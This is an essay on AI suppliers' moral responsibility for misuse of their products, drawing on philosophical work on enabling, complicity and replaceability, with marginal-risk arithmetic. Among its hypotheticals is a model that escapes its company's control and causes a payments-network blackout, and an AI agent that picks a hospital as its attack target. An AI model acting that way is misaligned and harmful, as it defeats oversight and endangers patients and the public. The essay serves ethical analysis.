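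Others hold weaker versions. Adam Hosein, who writes about the ethics of war, suggests that each free choice between a contributor and a harm reduces the contributor's responsibility without eliminating it. After enough such choices, too little responsibility remains to justify using lethal force against the contributor. Strong agency reduces it more than weak agency does, so a willing soldier reduces the responsibility of the people behind him more than a man acting at gunpoint does. If Hosein is right, an AI supplier's responsibility depends partly on its position in the chain, and a chip maker that sold to a cloud provider that rented to the criminals is less responsible than the cloud provider.

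Adil Haque argues that people must accept death rather than kill an innocent person, but needn't accept death rather than contribute indirectly to a killing by someone else. He makes exceptions for those who control the killer like a tool and for those who carry out the killing jointly, such as the driver of the van in an ambush. On his view, indirect contributors still have a duty, but a weaker one, which is close to Barry and Øverland's position on enabling.

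### The case against

Helen Frowe rejects both versions. In her example Bomb, A designs a bomb, B builds it, and C, a British combatant, drops it on a German factory. A German combatant then bombs a British factory in return. Philosophers have described both C and the German as intervening agents, but Frowe distinguishes between them. C provoked the German's attack but didn't give him the means to carry it out, whereas A and B gave C the means to carry out his. AI's suppliers are like A and B. Researchers who publish a training method resemble the designer, and a developer that uses it to build a model resembles the builder.

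Frowe argues that a person's position in such a chain doesn't affect their responsibility by comparing two ways of burning down a house. Ten people know that the owner is trapped inside and decide to make a small fire big enough to kill her. In one version they pass logs along a line, and only the last person throws them on the fire. In the other they stand in a circle and all throw logs. If each free choice lowered the responsibility of everyone earlier in the chain, the first person in the line would be less responsible than anyone in the circle, which is hard to believe.

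A defender of the traditional view can answer that the ten act together, and that everyone already makes an exception for joint wrongdoing. Frowe replies with the case of Albert, who discovers that his neighbours are hiding Beth, a Jewish woman, and intends to tell the Nazi authorities. He controls no one and takes no part in the raid, and many officials would have to act in turn between his report and her death. Frowe thinks Beth may still kill him if nothing else will save her. Frowe also thinks that a notion of joint wrongdoing broad enough to include Albert would include people who supply weapons.

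Frowe suggests that distance seems to matter because distant contributors usually know less. A friend who lends a robber a gun for the job knows about the robbery, while a shop assistant who sells a gun that a customer later uses in a robbery usually doesn't. More steps don't always make the harm less likely either, since four relay runners may get a baton to the finish when one runner would have collapsed on the way. Her examples are persuasive about people like Albert, who know exactly what they are helping to bring about. They give much less reason to hold the shop assistant responsible, and most of AI's suppliers are closer to the shop assistant.

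Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that causal chains can pass through people. If someone pays a hitman, who then kills the victim, the killing is a consequence of the payment, even though the hitman chose to do it. He might have changed his mind, but in causal terms this is like the wind changing after someone has thrown a ball. Claiming that the person who paid him also *killed* the victim, however, would erase the hitman's part. On Gardner's analysis, to kill is to cause a death other than by contributing to a killing by someone else, and the same applies to torturing and enslaving. Both people therefore bring about the death, but the hitman answers for killing the victim and the person who paid him answers for contributing to that killing.

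Gardner also keeps a narrower form of the old rule, under which people contribute to a death but don't cause it when their contribution leads to the death through an abnormal action or event. In the hospital case, the developer contributed to the patient's death but didn't kill the patient. Whether it also caused the death depends on whether a criminal attack using its model counts as abnormal, and such attacks get harder to call abnormal as they become common.

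Blomberg (2023) makes a more radical argument in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*. In his case Lone Killer, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots him, with an 80 per cent chance of success. In Testimony, Stringer tells the vengeful Omar a truth he didn't know, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer knows there is an 80 per cent chance that Omar will respond by killing Mouzone, and Omar freely does so. Blomberg argues that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both cases. Each time he freely moves his body, whether his finger or his tongue, intending and foreseeing that this will lead to Mouzone's death in roughly the way it does. If that is enough to make him answerable for what a bullet does, Blomberg sees no reason why it should not be enough when another person carries out his intention.

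None of this excuses Omar. Blomberg denies that blaming one person more means blaming another less, so Omar and Stringer can both be fully to blame. A supplier therefore can't escape blame by arguing that the criminals are fully to blame for an attack. But Blomberg says that anyone who recklessly or negligently leads another person to do wrong is plausibly less than fully to blame, and he assumes that people can be to blame for results that are partly a matter of luck. He also allows that the traditional doctrine may be good policy for courts, which usually can't establish how much the first person foresaw.

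These arguments make it hard to believe that someone else's free choice is enough to clear the supplier of responsibility. They are compatible with the view that such a choice usually reduces what the supplier must sacrifice, because it usually indicates that the supplier knew less and had less control than the wrongdoer.

### A wrong done to the supplier

Bazargan-Forward argues that an enabler's involvement makes the wrongdoer's conduct worse, rather than asking whether the wrongdoer's choice makes the enabler's conduct less bad. In his example Bulldozer, a construction company employee carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The employee gives her the opportunity, but only she can decide whether his mistake will contribute to a theft. By taking the bulldozer, she uses his mistake for an end he rejects and makes him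 answerable for the damage, since its victims may now ask him for compensation. She wrongs him as well as the owners of the property.

Bazargan-Forward thinks this holds even if the enabler never has to pay. In another example, Murder, an assassin buys a rifle from the only available seller, who suspects that she has a criminal purpose. She misses her target and kills a bystander who leaves behind nobody entitled to compensation. The seller owes no one anything, but others would have been entitled to burden him if it had done any good, and Bazargan-Forward regards being in that position as a loss in itself. His view affects how much force people may use. If breaking the assassin's wrist would be slightly too much force to prevent one wrong, it might not be too much to prevent two.

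In the hospital case, this means the criminals wrong the developer as well as the patient. Many developers would agree, and a company whose researchers meant to help small hospitals read X-rays does have a grievance against people who use the model to attack one, but that grievance doesn't excuse the company. Bazargan-Forward compares the enabler to a woman who walks to an ice-cream parlour through a district full of muggers. Her knowledge of the danger doesn't make the mugging any less wrong. But she risks only her own safety, while a developer that expects misuse risks other people's.

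Bazargan-Forward also accepts that an enabler can lose the right to complain. In Firearm Dump, a man too lazy to dispose of his guns properly throws them out of his car window in a crime-ridden district, and a criminal kills someone with one of them. Bazargan-Forward says that the criminal wrongs the man, but that it would be hypocritical of the man to object. A company that ignored its own staff's warnings about misuse would be in much the same position. Bazargan-Forward explicitly leaves open whether the criminals' choice makes the enabler's conduct less bad, so his argument can't be used to shift responsibility from the supplier to its customers.

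### What the supplier intends, knows, should foresee or could imagine

If distance in the chain matters mainly because it affects what the supplier knows, then we need to distinguish the supplier's possible states of mind. A supplier may *intend* the harm. Suppose an employee of the cloud provider has a grudge against the hospital and rents servers to the group in the hope that it will attack. By Blomberg's reasoning he is fully to blame, even if the attack is unlikely to succeed. Frowe imagines a killer who finds his gun heavy, takes out one of its six bullets, and then shoots his victim. Removing the bullet lowers the chance of a death, but the killer is no less responsible for it.

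A supplier may *know* about the harm without wanting it. The provider's security staff might discover what the group is doing and leave the account open because the group pays on time. Barry's arms seller is in this position, as is the lender in Bazargan-Forward's example Race, who lets a friend borrow a car knowing that the friend will use it in an illegal street race. A pedestrian is badly hurt. Neither the lender nor the driver wanted that, but it would be strange for the lender to say that only the driver bears any responsibility. The compensation ratings in the cart experiments support the same conclusion.

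A supplier may not know about a harm that it *should foresee*. The construction worker in Bulldozer never thought about vandals, but he should have, because he left the keys in the machine overnight. The cloud provider is similarly careless if a quick search would have shown that its customer's business did not exist. It is more to blame if it avoided searching because it didn't want to know. The seller in Murder, who suspects his customer, is more to blame than a careless supplier but less than one who knows.

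Finally, there are harms that a supplier could imagine but has no reason to expect. McMahan describes a case in which a villain secretly wires a man's mobile phone to a bomb, so that the man's next call sets it off. Anyone can imagine this, but nobody has to stop making phone calls because of it. The chip maker in the hospital case is in nearly the same position. It can imagine one of the chips it sold to the cloud provider being used to run an attack on a hospital, but nothing about the sale gave it reason to expect one.

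The developer is the hardest case, because it doesn't know about the group yet may be close to certain that *someone* will misuse its model. By Bazargan-Forward's arithmetic, if a supply raises the chance of a criminal act by 10 per cent, and the act has a 20 per cent chance of killing someone, the supplier adds a risk of only 2 per cent, a tenth of the risk that the criminal imposes. This holds for one supplier and one possible criminal, but he points out that it can fail when several people might use what the supplier provides. If each download of a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a fatal attack, the chance of at least one attack is about 63 per cent with a million downloads and above 99.99 per cent with ten million. The developer imposes that combined risk, which is far greater than the risk any single user imposes.

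The developer may be as sure as the arms seller that its product will hurt someone, but it would have to do more to prevent the harm. The arms seller can turn away the dictator and lose one sale. The developer can't pick out the users who will do harm among its millions of users, so it would have to withhold the weights from all of them or release a weaker model. It can foresee the harm without knowing who will cause it, but because preventing it would affect every user, the developer may have a good reason not to.

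Gardner adds that people can justify an act only by considerations they acted on. A developer that released its weights to embarrass a competitor, and gave no thought to misuse, can't defend itself by pointing to the students and small laboratories that benefited. The release may still have been good on balance, but the developer didn't do it for that reason, and only luck distinguishes it from a developer whose careless release did more harm than good.

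### Complicity

Lawyers and philosophers call taking part in someone else's wrong "complicity". On Gardner's account, a principal commits the wrong and an accomplice makes a difference to the world *through* the principal. Gardner says that I am responsible for my actions and you for yours, but that my actions include my contributions to yours. The criminals therefore have to justify breaking into the hospital, and a supplier has to justify helping them. One may have a decent justification even if the other has none.

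Complicity differs from enabling because it is a relation to a wrongdoer and not only to a harm. In Remove, Sue enables the injury but is nobody's accomplice, since the cart started rolling without anyone doing wrong. In the hospital case, if the staff had restored the records within minutes and no ambulance had turned back, the suppliers would have enabled little harm, but they could still have been accomplices to the group's break-in.

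The idea also covers people whose help wasn't needed. Gardner imagines someone lending tools to a burglar who would have got into the house anyway, and someone urging on a kidnapper who had already made up his mind. He argues that both are complicit as long as the tools helped the burglar and the urging encouraged the kidnapper. If the burglar left the tools in her van, the lender only tried to help. By this standard, supplying the industry isn't enough to make a chip maker complicit in an attack, because its chips must have contributed to that attack. Whether a supplier can excuse itself by saying that the criminals would have managed without it is a separate question about replaceability.

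Gardner goes further than most people would in thinking that simply failing to prevent a wrong can make a person an accomplice, because everybody has reason to care about everybody's wrongdoing. This doesn't make everyone an accomplice to everything, since people are usually best placed to control their own conduct and would waste attention policing everyone else's. That excuse therefore becomes weaker the more easily a supplier can see and stop its customers' wrongs. A cloud provider that receives a credible report about an account is better placed than almost anyone to act on it, while a researcher whose paper is already public has hardly any control over its readers.

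Some writers extend complicity to conduct after the harm. Gardner thinks companies that take advantage of infrastructure built by slaves are arguably complicit in a sense, though calling it complicity may be misleading. The same question would arise if a cloud provider learned the truth after the patient's death and kept the group's fees. It would be profiting from a killing, even though keeping the money did not enable it.

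Whether a supplier counts as an accomplice also depends on whether its reasons for helping are part of the test. One approach is to call any supplier that contributes to a wrong an accomplice, and then ask whether it was justified. Gardner thinks that at least some questions of justification come first, so a person with a good enough reason for helping may not be complicit at all. The choice makes little practical difference to a developer, which owes an explanation either way. But on Gardner's approach, accusing a developer of complicity implies that its explanation has failed, and critics who use the word should be ready to show that.

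Calling a supplier complicit doesn't settle how much it must give up. Blomberg notes that the legal philosopher Michael Moore, and Bazargan-Forward in other work, think the law doesn't need a separate kind of liability for accomplices, because ordinary principles about causing and foreseeing harm already cover them. If they are right, the label mainly identifies whom the supplier has associated itself with.

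### When the person in between is careless

In the runaway case, nobody wants the payments network to fail, and the company that builds the escaped model only takes risks. This changes the chip maker's position in several ways, mostly for the worse.

Hart and Honoré's traditional principle relieves the first person of responsibility when the second recklessly courts the harm, as well as when the second intends it. The chip maker is therefore relieved if the company's directors understood the danger and went ahead, but not if they foolishly failed to understand it, because then they didn't act with full information. This means the chip maker would do best to sell to people who know how dangerous their project is, which can't be the right guide to whom a responsible seller should supply.

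The moral gap between the supplier and its customer is also smaller in the runaway case. In the hospital case, the cloud provider can say that the criminals set out to do something it would never do. In the runaway case, the company endangered other people to make money and stay ahead of its rivals, and a chip maker that saw signs of this and sold to it anyway may have done the same. Race has this structure, since the lender and the driver both put pedestrians at risk and neither wishes them harm. Bazargan-Forward still thinks that the driver wrongs the lender, which in the runaway case would mean that the company wrongs the chip maker by making it answerable for the disaster. It sounds much less convincing to say that the chip maker is wronged in this way, when it sold the chips for this project, than to say the same of someone whose bulldozer is stolen by a vandal.

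Carelessness is also often easier to foresee than malice. Criminals hide their plans from their suppliers. A company that skips testing may have told its investors how fast it plans to move, and its suppliers may know its staff and schedules. A chip maker that knows these things cannot claim it was deceived, as a supplier could if criminals had bought from it under a false business name.

Kadish observed that people don't treat recklessness about what another person may do as comparable to recklessness about nature. Bazargan-Forward compares the two in a pair of bulldozer cases. In one, an employee leaves the keys out and a vandal causes the damage. In the other, he forgets the parking brake when a gale is coming, and the wind pushes the machine backwards. Bazargan-Forward concludes only that the employee's conduct is no less bad merely because the vandal makes him contribute to the damage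 against his will, since the wind can do the same. A careless company falls somewhere between the vandal and the wind, because it makes choices, but pressure from competitors can make them nearly as predictable as the weather.

A supplier's task is easier in one way when the customer is careless rather than malicious. It is useless to ask a criminal group to promise not to attack hospitals, so a supplier that recognises such a group can only refuse to sell to it. A careless company also wants to avoid a disaster, so its supplier can make the sale conditional on testing, pass on warnings, or insist on an outside check of its work. The chip maker may therefore be able to reduce the danger without losing the customer, and if it can do so cheaply, it has little excuse for not trying.

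### When the thing in between is an AI system

So far the tools have done what people told them to. An AI system that operates a computer by itself chooses steps that nobody specified, and may choose targets as well. A criminal could tell it only to make money, and the system could choose the hospital to attack. In the runaway case, the model takes its decisive steps after the company has lost control of it.

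In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard examines this question through driverless cars. People design, own or ride in the car, but the machine is the immediate agent that swerves or doesn't. She argues that we can't simply assume that designing a machine to do harm has the same moral significance as doing harm oneself. How the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies depends on how we understand the machine's behaviour, what forms the machines take, and what people expect of those who program, make and own them. Some of this is undecided, and she suggests that settling it may mean negotiating new conventions as well as discovering how the old distinctions apply.

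Woollard's short essay *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* shows why the distinction between doing and allowing harm can't simply be dropped. A trolley is carrying a badly injured passenger to hospital, and an innocent person is trapped on the track. If the driver carries on, the trolley will kill that person, but if he stops, the passenger will die. She thinks he must stop, because carrying on would be doing harm. A self-driving car carrying the same passenger should also stop for a trapped pedestrian. Few people would want cars that treat running someone over as no worse than failing to get a patient to hospital in time.

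The usual rules against doing harm protect people from other people. Lightning breaks no moral rule when it strikes a walker. If a self-driving car isn't a moral agent, perhaps because it has no real beliefs and can't act on moral reasons, it is unclear how a rule against harming could bind it. Philosophers disagree about whether such machines are agents. Christian List compares them to companies, which can arguably hold beliefs and act on them without having conscious experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm points out that it matters why doing harm is wrong. If it is wrong because of the victim's moral status, a machine can violate that status as a human can. If it is wrong because of something in the point of view of the person acting, the rule may not apply to a machine that has no point of view.

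We treat an ordinary car as an extension of its driver's body, so when it hits someone, the driver has done harm. Woollard says that we do not yet have a settled understanding of this kind for self-driving cars, and the question is even less settled for AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers. A person who launches such a system might count as doing whatever it does, as a driver does with a car, or only as having released something dangerous.

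Whether the runaway model is an agent matters less for suppliers than it seems, because neither answer does much to reduce their responsibility. If it isn't an agent, it makes no free choice that could break the chain, and the company that launched it is close to having pushed the cart. The company's choice is then the only free one between the chip maker and the blackout of the payments network. If the model is an agent that can deserve blame, Blomberg's point about the pie still holds, and the model's blame subtracts nothing from anyone else's. The company might try Gardner's narrower exception and argue that the model's behaviour was an abnormal event. That would work only if nobody had reason to expect the behaviour, which is a weak argument from a company that built a system to act on its own and then skipped most of the testing.

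The developer of the weights also contributes more when the model itself acts. A gun maker has no say in whom the owner shoots, but a developer trains the dispositions that determine how its model behaves, including whether it stops when a task leads it to a hospital. If the model itself picks the target, the developer's work shapes a decision that a gun's user would make. That makes the developer more like someone who trains a guard dog and gives it away than someone who sells a gun. If the criminals retrain the model until it ignores hospitals' distress, they take over much of that role, and the developer's part shrinks back towards the gun maker's.

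On Woollard's account, a developer's duties could become more demanding over time. By her definition, an absence can be part of the sequence leading to harm when it goes against what everyone takes for granted. People already take for granted that a car maker fits working brakes. If they come to expect in the same way that a developer keeps its systems from breaking into hospitals, a missing safeguard could become part of the sequence that leads to the patient's death, and leaving it out could count as doing harm. These conventions would have to develop while companies are already selling the systems.

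## Does it matter that someone else would have supplied it anyway?

The developer in the hospital case can admit that it helped the criminals and still defend itself. Many other open-weight models were a download away, and if it had kept its own weights private, the group would have used one of those. The staff would have lost their records on the same night, and the patient would have died on the same drive. A cloud provider or a chip maker can tell a similar story about its competitors. This defence is the replaceability argument:

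1. When supplying something is wrong, it is wrong because of the harm that people suffer as a result.
2. If this supplier refuses, another will supply the same thing to the same customer.
3. The victims will therefore suffer just as much whether or not this supplier refuses.
4. So this supplier does nothing wrong by going ahead.

People defended arms sales this way long before anyone sold AI. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls it the inconsequence argument and notes that people used it to justify arming South Africa under apartheid. In 2014, after Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the gas's origin "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought it from the United States.

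The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 article, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job in a chemical weapons laboratory because someone else will take it if he doesn't. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the article, Glover accepts that an act is not wrong if it truly makes no difference. But he thinks people often wrongly believe that their acts make no difference. Some misjudge scale. A donor who says her gift won't end a famine is right, but the gift may still save someone's life.

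Glover argues that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, though others treat a small share as nothing. This holds even if nobody could detect that fraction alone. He imagines a hundred bandits who raid a hundred villagers, each with a hundred beans for lunch. Every bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but each bandit has taken a hundred, which is a whole lunch.

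He treats harms with a sharp threshold differently. Once a candidate has a majority, further votes change nothing. Chip sales could work either way. If every extra chip makes a reckless company's model slightly more dangerous, each seller is responsible for its share. But if the company needs 10,000 chips to train the model at all and has bought 15,000 from several sellers, any one small seller's refusal would have prevented nothing.

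### What the supplier would have to know

A seller can claim afterwards that a sale made no difference, or predict beforehand that it probably won't. Christensen thinks that judging sales in hindsight leaves too much to luck. Suppose a seller sees strong evidence that nobody else is offering the same weapons at the same price, sells them to a brutal regime anyway, and later discovers that another firm was offering them. The sale made no difference, but the seller took a serious risk with other people's lives. In another of his cases, the evidence suggests that a sale will make no difference, but the official who approves it never checks it. Christensen thinks she still appears to act wrongly. Regimes buy weapons to use on people, and they usually choose a seller for a reason such as quality or price, so she should presume that the sale matters until she has evidence that it doesn't.

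So a seller has to know not only that other sellers exist, but how much they can provide, how soon and at what price, and whether their governments might block the sale. If Britain sells to Bahrain more cheaply than the United States would, Bahrain's government can spend the savings on more weapons. Christensen adds that Britain sometimes issues export licences with no limit on quantity. A government that doesn't know how much its firms have sold can hardly claim to know that the sales make no difference.

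An AI developer would need similar evidence. A criminal group that picked one model out of dozens probably found it more capable, cheaper to run or easier to retrain. A developer that advertises its model as the strongest anyone can download will struggle to argue that another would have done as well. A chip maker would have to show that its rivals make comparable chips and have some to spare. Publishers of a training method would have to show that another team was about to find it. Christensen's presumption is weaker here than for weapons, since most people who download a language model don't want to hurt anyone. Still, a supplier that relies on the replaceability argument is making a claim about its competitors and can reasonably be expected to have checked it.

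Glover also worried that if people came to accept the argument, they would excuse all sorts of terrible conduct by falsely claiming that it made no difference. This is a particular danger when the person judging whether a competitor would have stepped in also stands to profit from the sale.

### Contributing without making a difference

Even if the supplier has confirmed that its competitor would have made the same sale on the same day, that may not excuse the sale. Frances Howard-Snyder's case of Franz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, suggests why. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death. If he had stayed at home, his friend Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. Franz still kills the prisoner, and Howard-Snyder says that Hans's availability does not lessen Franz's wrongdoing.

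A supplier can answer that Franz does the torturing himself, while it only provides something. But Barry's *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* gives other cases that don't depend on cruelty. Ten people push a boulder off a hill and crush the people below, though any five of them could have moved it. Ten people, acting independently, put waste into a river and poison Sally, who lives downstream, though any five loads would have killed her. Philosophers call such harms overdetermined. No individual makes a difference to whether they happen, yet somebody must have killed Sally, and Barry thinks we would rightly scoff at a polluter who pointed to the other nine as an excuse.

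Voting raises the same problem. If ten people vote on whether to hire a hitman to break a rival's legs, and eight vote in favour, no single one of their votes was necessary. All eight are still plainly responsible, along with the hitman.

Most AI suppliers are in Franz's position rather than the polluters', because their competitors are ready to supply but haven't yet contributed to the harm. If anything, this weakens the excuse. In the river case, nine other people share the blame for Sally's death. But if a group attacks a hospital with one developer's model, the developers whose models it could have used instead have contributed nothing to that attack.

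Replaceability may still matter. In Bernard Williams's example, a soldier is about to shoot twenty villagers and offers to spare nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots one. Many people who reject consequentialism think that Jim may accept. They would object if the soldier asked him to shoot someone in the next village who was in no danger, so it must matter that the victim would have died anyway. In Victor Tadros's version, the soldier means to shoot only one villager, and Jim will get some jellybeans if he does it instead. The victim is no worse off than before, but Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to shoot. Jim needs a good reason to take part in a killing even if it is inevitable, and saving nineteen lives may be one.

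Christensen points out that Jim has to kill the villager to get his jellybeans, whereas an arms exporter's plan succeeds as soon as the buyer pays, even if rebels destroy the weapons on delivery. The exporter foresees the harm without intending it, but Christensen suggests that it still treats other people's misfortune as a chance to profit, including the misfortune of having several sellers ready to arm their oppressors. A funeral director also profits from people's misfortune, but by easing it.

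Barry and Øverland hold that duties are most stringent for people without whom the victim would have suffered no loss. Someone whose contribution made no difference therefore has a weaker duty not to contribute, but it is still much stronger than a bystander's duty, because the contributor belongs to the group that actually brought the harm about.

Barry tests this with the case of Susan, one of the ten people upstream, who can save two innocent strangers only by dumping her waste in the river. If the others will dump enough to kill Sally whatever Susan does, Barry thinks Susan may dump hers too. But if Sally will live unless Susan adds her load, Susan may not, even to save the two. Nor may she poison the river just to avoid a trip to the town dump. If she would lose her job by refusing, she might be justified, but she would still owe Sally compensation. If nobody could collect from the other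 polluters, it isn't clear that Susan would owe only a tiny share.

Anne Polkamp criticizes this account in *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019), where she examines the case Barry and Øverland use to develop it. Tom and fifty others shovel garden waste into a lake, the water rises, and Robinson drowns on his island. Forty loads would have been enough to drown him. If people add their loads one at a time, the first forty kill Robinson and the last eleven contribute nothing, but if they all shovel at once, each probably helps to raise the water that kills him. Barry and Øverland base Tom's reason not to shovel on the chance that he will be among those who cause the drowning.

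Polkamp compares this with Shelly Kagan's account, which considers only the chance of making a difference. Suppose a shop orders 25 more chickens from the factory every time it sells 25. A customer who has no idea how many others will buy one has roughly a one in 25 chance of triggering an order of 25, so on average her purchase adds one chicken. But if everyone knows that the shop will sell exactly 67, no customer makes a difference, because the shop would still order 50 if any one of them didn't buy. Barry and Øverland can still object to the first 50 purchases but, like Kagan, they can't object to the last 17 if those buyers know their place in the queue. Polkamp finds this hard to accept, because there seems to be something wrong with buying factory-farmed meat or voting for an evil politician even for people who know they aren't contributing to the result.

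She also thinks that large benefits will outweigh Barry and Øverland's constraint too easily when the chance of contributing is small. And it isn't clear why belonging to a very large group should matter. In her example, Mary takes her car for a joyride in the desert. Even if its exhaust makes a drought slightly worse, the effect on any victim is too small to notice. We can say that the drivers together acted wrongly without saying that Mary did.

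Barry replies that we do hold individual members responsible. If ten polluters owe Sally compensation, each must be liable for some of it. If the only way to save her is to stop them by force, we may impose burdens on each of them that we could not impose on innocent bystanders. Both judgements are hard to explain if none of the ten has done anything wrong.

Polkamp's point about Mary has less force against most AI suppliers than against drivers, because a single model can do much of the work in an attack. It may have some force for a chip maker whose products are a small part of a vast data centre. Polkamp's worry about benefits is more serious for developers, since a widely used open-weight model may help millions of people. Her point about the last 17 customers would apply to a developer that releases the fiftieth model of the same strength when criminals already have one they like.

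Gardner begins his article with Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a courageous person may be unable to keep a lie out of the world but can refuse to let it come through him. Gardner asks how a wrong could come *through* someone who had no influence on it. A developer does have such influence if the criminals used its model, even if, like Gardner's burglar with the borrowed tools, they would have managed without the help. But Gardner is inclined to think that people should care as much about other people's wrongs as about their own. If so, the developer achieves very little by refusing, because the criminals will use another developer's model and the world will contain just as many wrongs.

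### The insult in the offer

Christensen offers an objection that consequentialists can accept because it depends only on the effects of a sale. When Britain sells weapons to a government that beats its own citizens, those citizens may reasonably conclude that Britain doesn't care what happens to them. Christensen calls the resulting hurt an expressed harm. It depends on how the victims see the seller. They see only the weapons and have little reason to assume the best, so the harm can occur even if the seller carefully checked that the sale would make no difference.

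A seller might reply that a rival would otherwise have made the sale and delivered the insult. Christensen answers that sellers insult people with their offers as well as their sales. One country's sale of a batch of rifles replaces another's, but ten countries can offer rifles at once, and each offer adds an insult. The British government, for example, has invited officials from Bahrain and Saudi Arabia to the arms fair held in London every two years, and no other country's invitation replaces Britain's. Christensen's shorter piece, *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, compares the seller to an employer who turns down a black applicant for a good reason but behaves in a way that suggests racism, and so sends an insulting message without meaning to.

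Christensen argues against sellers trading in secret to avoid the insult, because the arms trade needs to be more open for other reasons, such as preventing corruption. He thinks a seller would do better to give the victims a share of its profits, as Britain could have done by funding Hong Kong's democracy movement, though he doubts any government would.

The argument is sound, but it applies to few of AI's suppliers. An expressed harm requires a victim who knows about the offer and reads it as contempt. The patient in the ambulance has never heard of the developer, and someone who has would be unlikely to see the public release of a general-purpose model as a message about hospital patients. Christensen's case is much closer to a cloud provider inviting a dictator's secret police to a demonstration of tools for tracking dissidents. Even there, the insult is probably a small part of what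 is wrong with the sale. Christensen himself says that a sale might do enough good to outweigh its expressed harms.

### Marginal risk

Discussions of AI often approach replaceability through marginal risk, the extra risk a product adds beyond what people could already do with other available means. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave the idea its best-known form. They were writing about deliberate misuse of open-weight models and compared them with closed models and older tools such as web search. Their framework has six steps, which the hospital case can illustrate:

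1. Identify the threat. Criminals might use the model to break into hospital networks.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Criminals already break into hospitals with ordinary hacking tools and stolen passwords.
3. Consider existing defences, such as software updates and backup copies of patients' records.
4. Look for evidence of the risk that open models add, given those tools and defences. Perhaps the model lets less skilled people carry out the same attacks, or lets skilled ones attack ten hospitals in the time they once needed for one.
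5. Ask how easily defenders can deal with the added risk. Hospitals might use the same model to find their own weaknesses.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two threats. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated discovery of software flaws, at least with the models of the time, and considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

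The framework is useful because it stops people from blaming AI for everything that criminals do with it. A government deciding whether to ban a type of model should want to know how many attacks a ban would prevent, and that depends on marginal risk. But marginal risk measures only the difference a product makes. If criminals use a new model in every attack, but an older one would have worked equally well, the new model's marginal risk is zero even though its developer has contributed to every attack. Anyone who concludes from the zero marginal risk that the developer has no responsibility relies on the first premise of the replaceability argument, that supplying something is wrong only because of its effect on how much harm people suffer. The cases of Franz and the polluters are reasons to doubt that premise.

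### A model released four months early

A hypothetical example shows how far the two measures can differ. A developer releases an open-weight model on 1 January. Criminals use it to carry out 10 attacks a month that they could not have managed with anything else available at the time. On 1 May a rival releases an equivalent model, as it would have done anyway. The criminals keep using the first model because they are used to it.

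By the end of the year the criminals have carried out 120 attacks, and the first developer has contributed to all of them. If it had released nothing, they would have had to wait for the rival's model in May and would have carried out 80, so it made a difference to 40. If half the criminals switch to the rival's model in May, the first developer contributes to only 80 attacks but still makes a difference to 40. If they all stay with its model for a second year, the first developer contributes to 240 attacks and still makes a difference to 40.

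In January, however, the developer can only guess what its rival will do. If there is some chance that the rival will never release its model, the expected difference over the first year is 40 attacks plus 80 times that chance.

| Chance that a rival releases an equivalent model on 1 May | Expected attacks the developer makes a difference to | Attacks the developer contributes to |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 120 |
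| 90% | 48 | 120 |
| 50% | 80 | 120 |
| 0% | 120 | 120 |

A developer that treats a 50 per cent chance as a certainty therefore underestimates the difference it makes by half. It makes a similar mistake if it assumes that its rival's model will be equally easy to misuse. Suppose the rival's model has better safeguards, so criminals could use it for only 6 attacks a month. The first developer then makes a difference to 40 attacks before May and 4 a month afterwards, or 72 altogether.

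The rival's timing may also depend on the first developer. Perhaps it would have waited until October, but released its model in May to avoid falling behind. The two releases were four months apart, but without the January release the criminals would have had nothing comparable until October, so the first developer made a difference to 90 attacks. Replaceability depends on what competitors *would have* done if the supplier had held back, and nobody can infer that from what they did after it went ahead.

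### When every supplier relies on the argument

Now suppose that two developers release equivalent models on the same day, and that each would have gone ahead without the other. The criminals carry out 120 attacks in the year. If only one developer had held back, the criminals would have used the other's model and carried out just as many, so the marginal risk of each release is zero. But the two releases are together responsible for all 120 attacks, because there would have been none if both developers had held back.

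Both developers may have reasoned correctly. Each predicted that the other would release its model, and each was right, partly because the other was making the same prediction. Hong Kong's police could buy tear gas from Britain or the United States, and if each government justifies its sales by saying the other would sell anyway, the police will always have a supplier. The polluters on Sally's river can all reason this way too, but Sally would have lived if enough of them had stopped, so the argument can't be a complete defence for any of them.

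Glover was unconvinced by a related objection, "What if everyone did that?", because he thought the answer depends too much on how one describes "that". It would be bad if everyone told lies, but not if everyone told lies to prevent murders, and the same lie could fit either description. The objection to the two developers avoids this difficulty because it concerns what two companies actually did, not what would happen if everyone released models.

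If one company is sure that the other won't stop, refusing alone would lose it customers and prevent nothing, which gives it some excuse for releasing the model. But refusing alone is rarely the only alternative. The company could offer to hold back if its rival does the same, support a law that binds both of them, or warn hospitals before the release. Someone who sincerely says "I would stop if the others did" has a reason to do such things. A company that uses the excuse while lobbying against such a law is helping to keep its rivals free to release the model if it refuses.

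OpenAI wrote a version of the argument into the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions resemble the checks Christensen demands of arms sellers. They don't solve the collective problem, though, because several companies with the same rule could each lower their requirements in response to the others.

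Developers can also raise the level of risk in small steps. Suppose each new model allows one more attack a month than the best model already available, and every developer considers one extra attack a month acceptable. After ten releases there are ten more attacks a month, though no developer has exceeded its limit, because each measures its marginal risk against a baseline that the others have raised. A developer can avoid this by also comparing its model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools criminals had before any of the ten releases.

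### When replaceability weakens a duty

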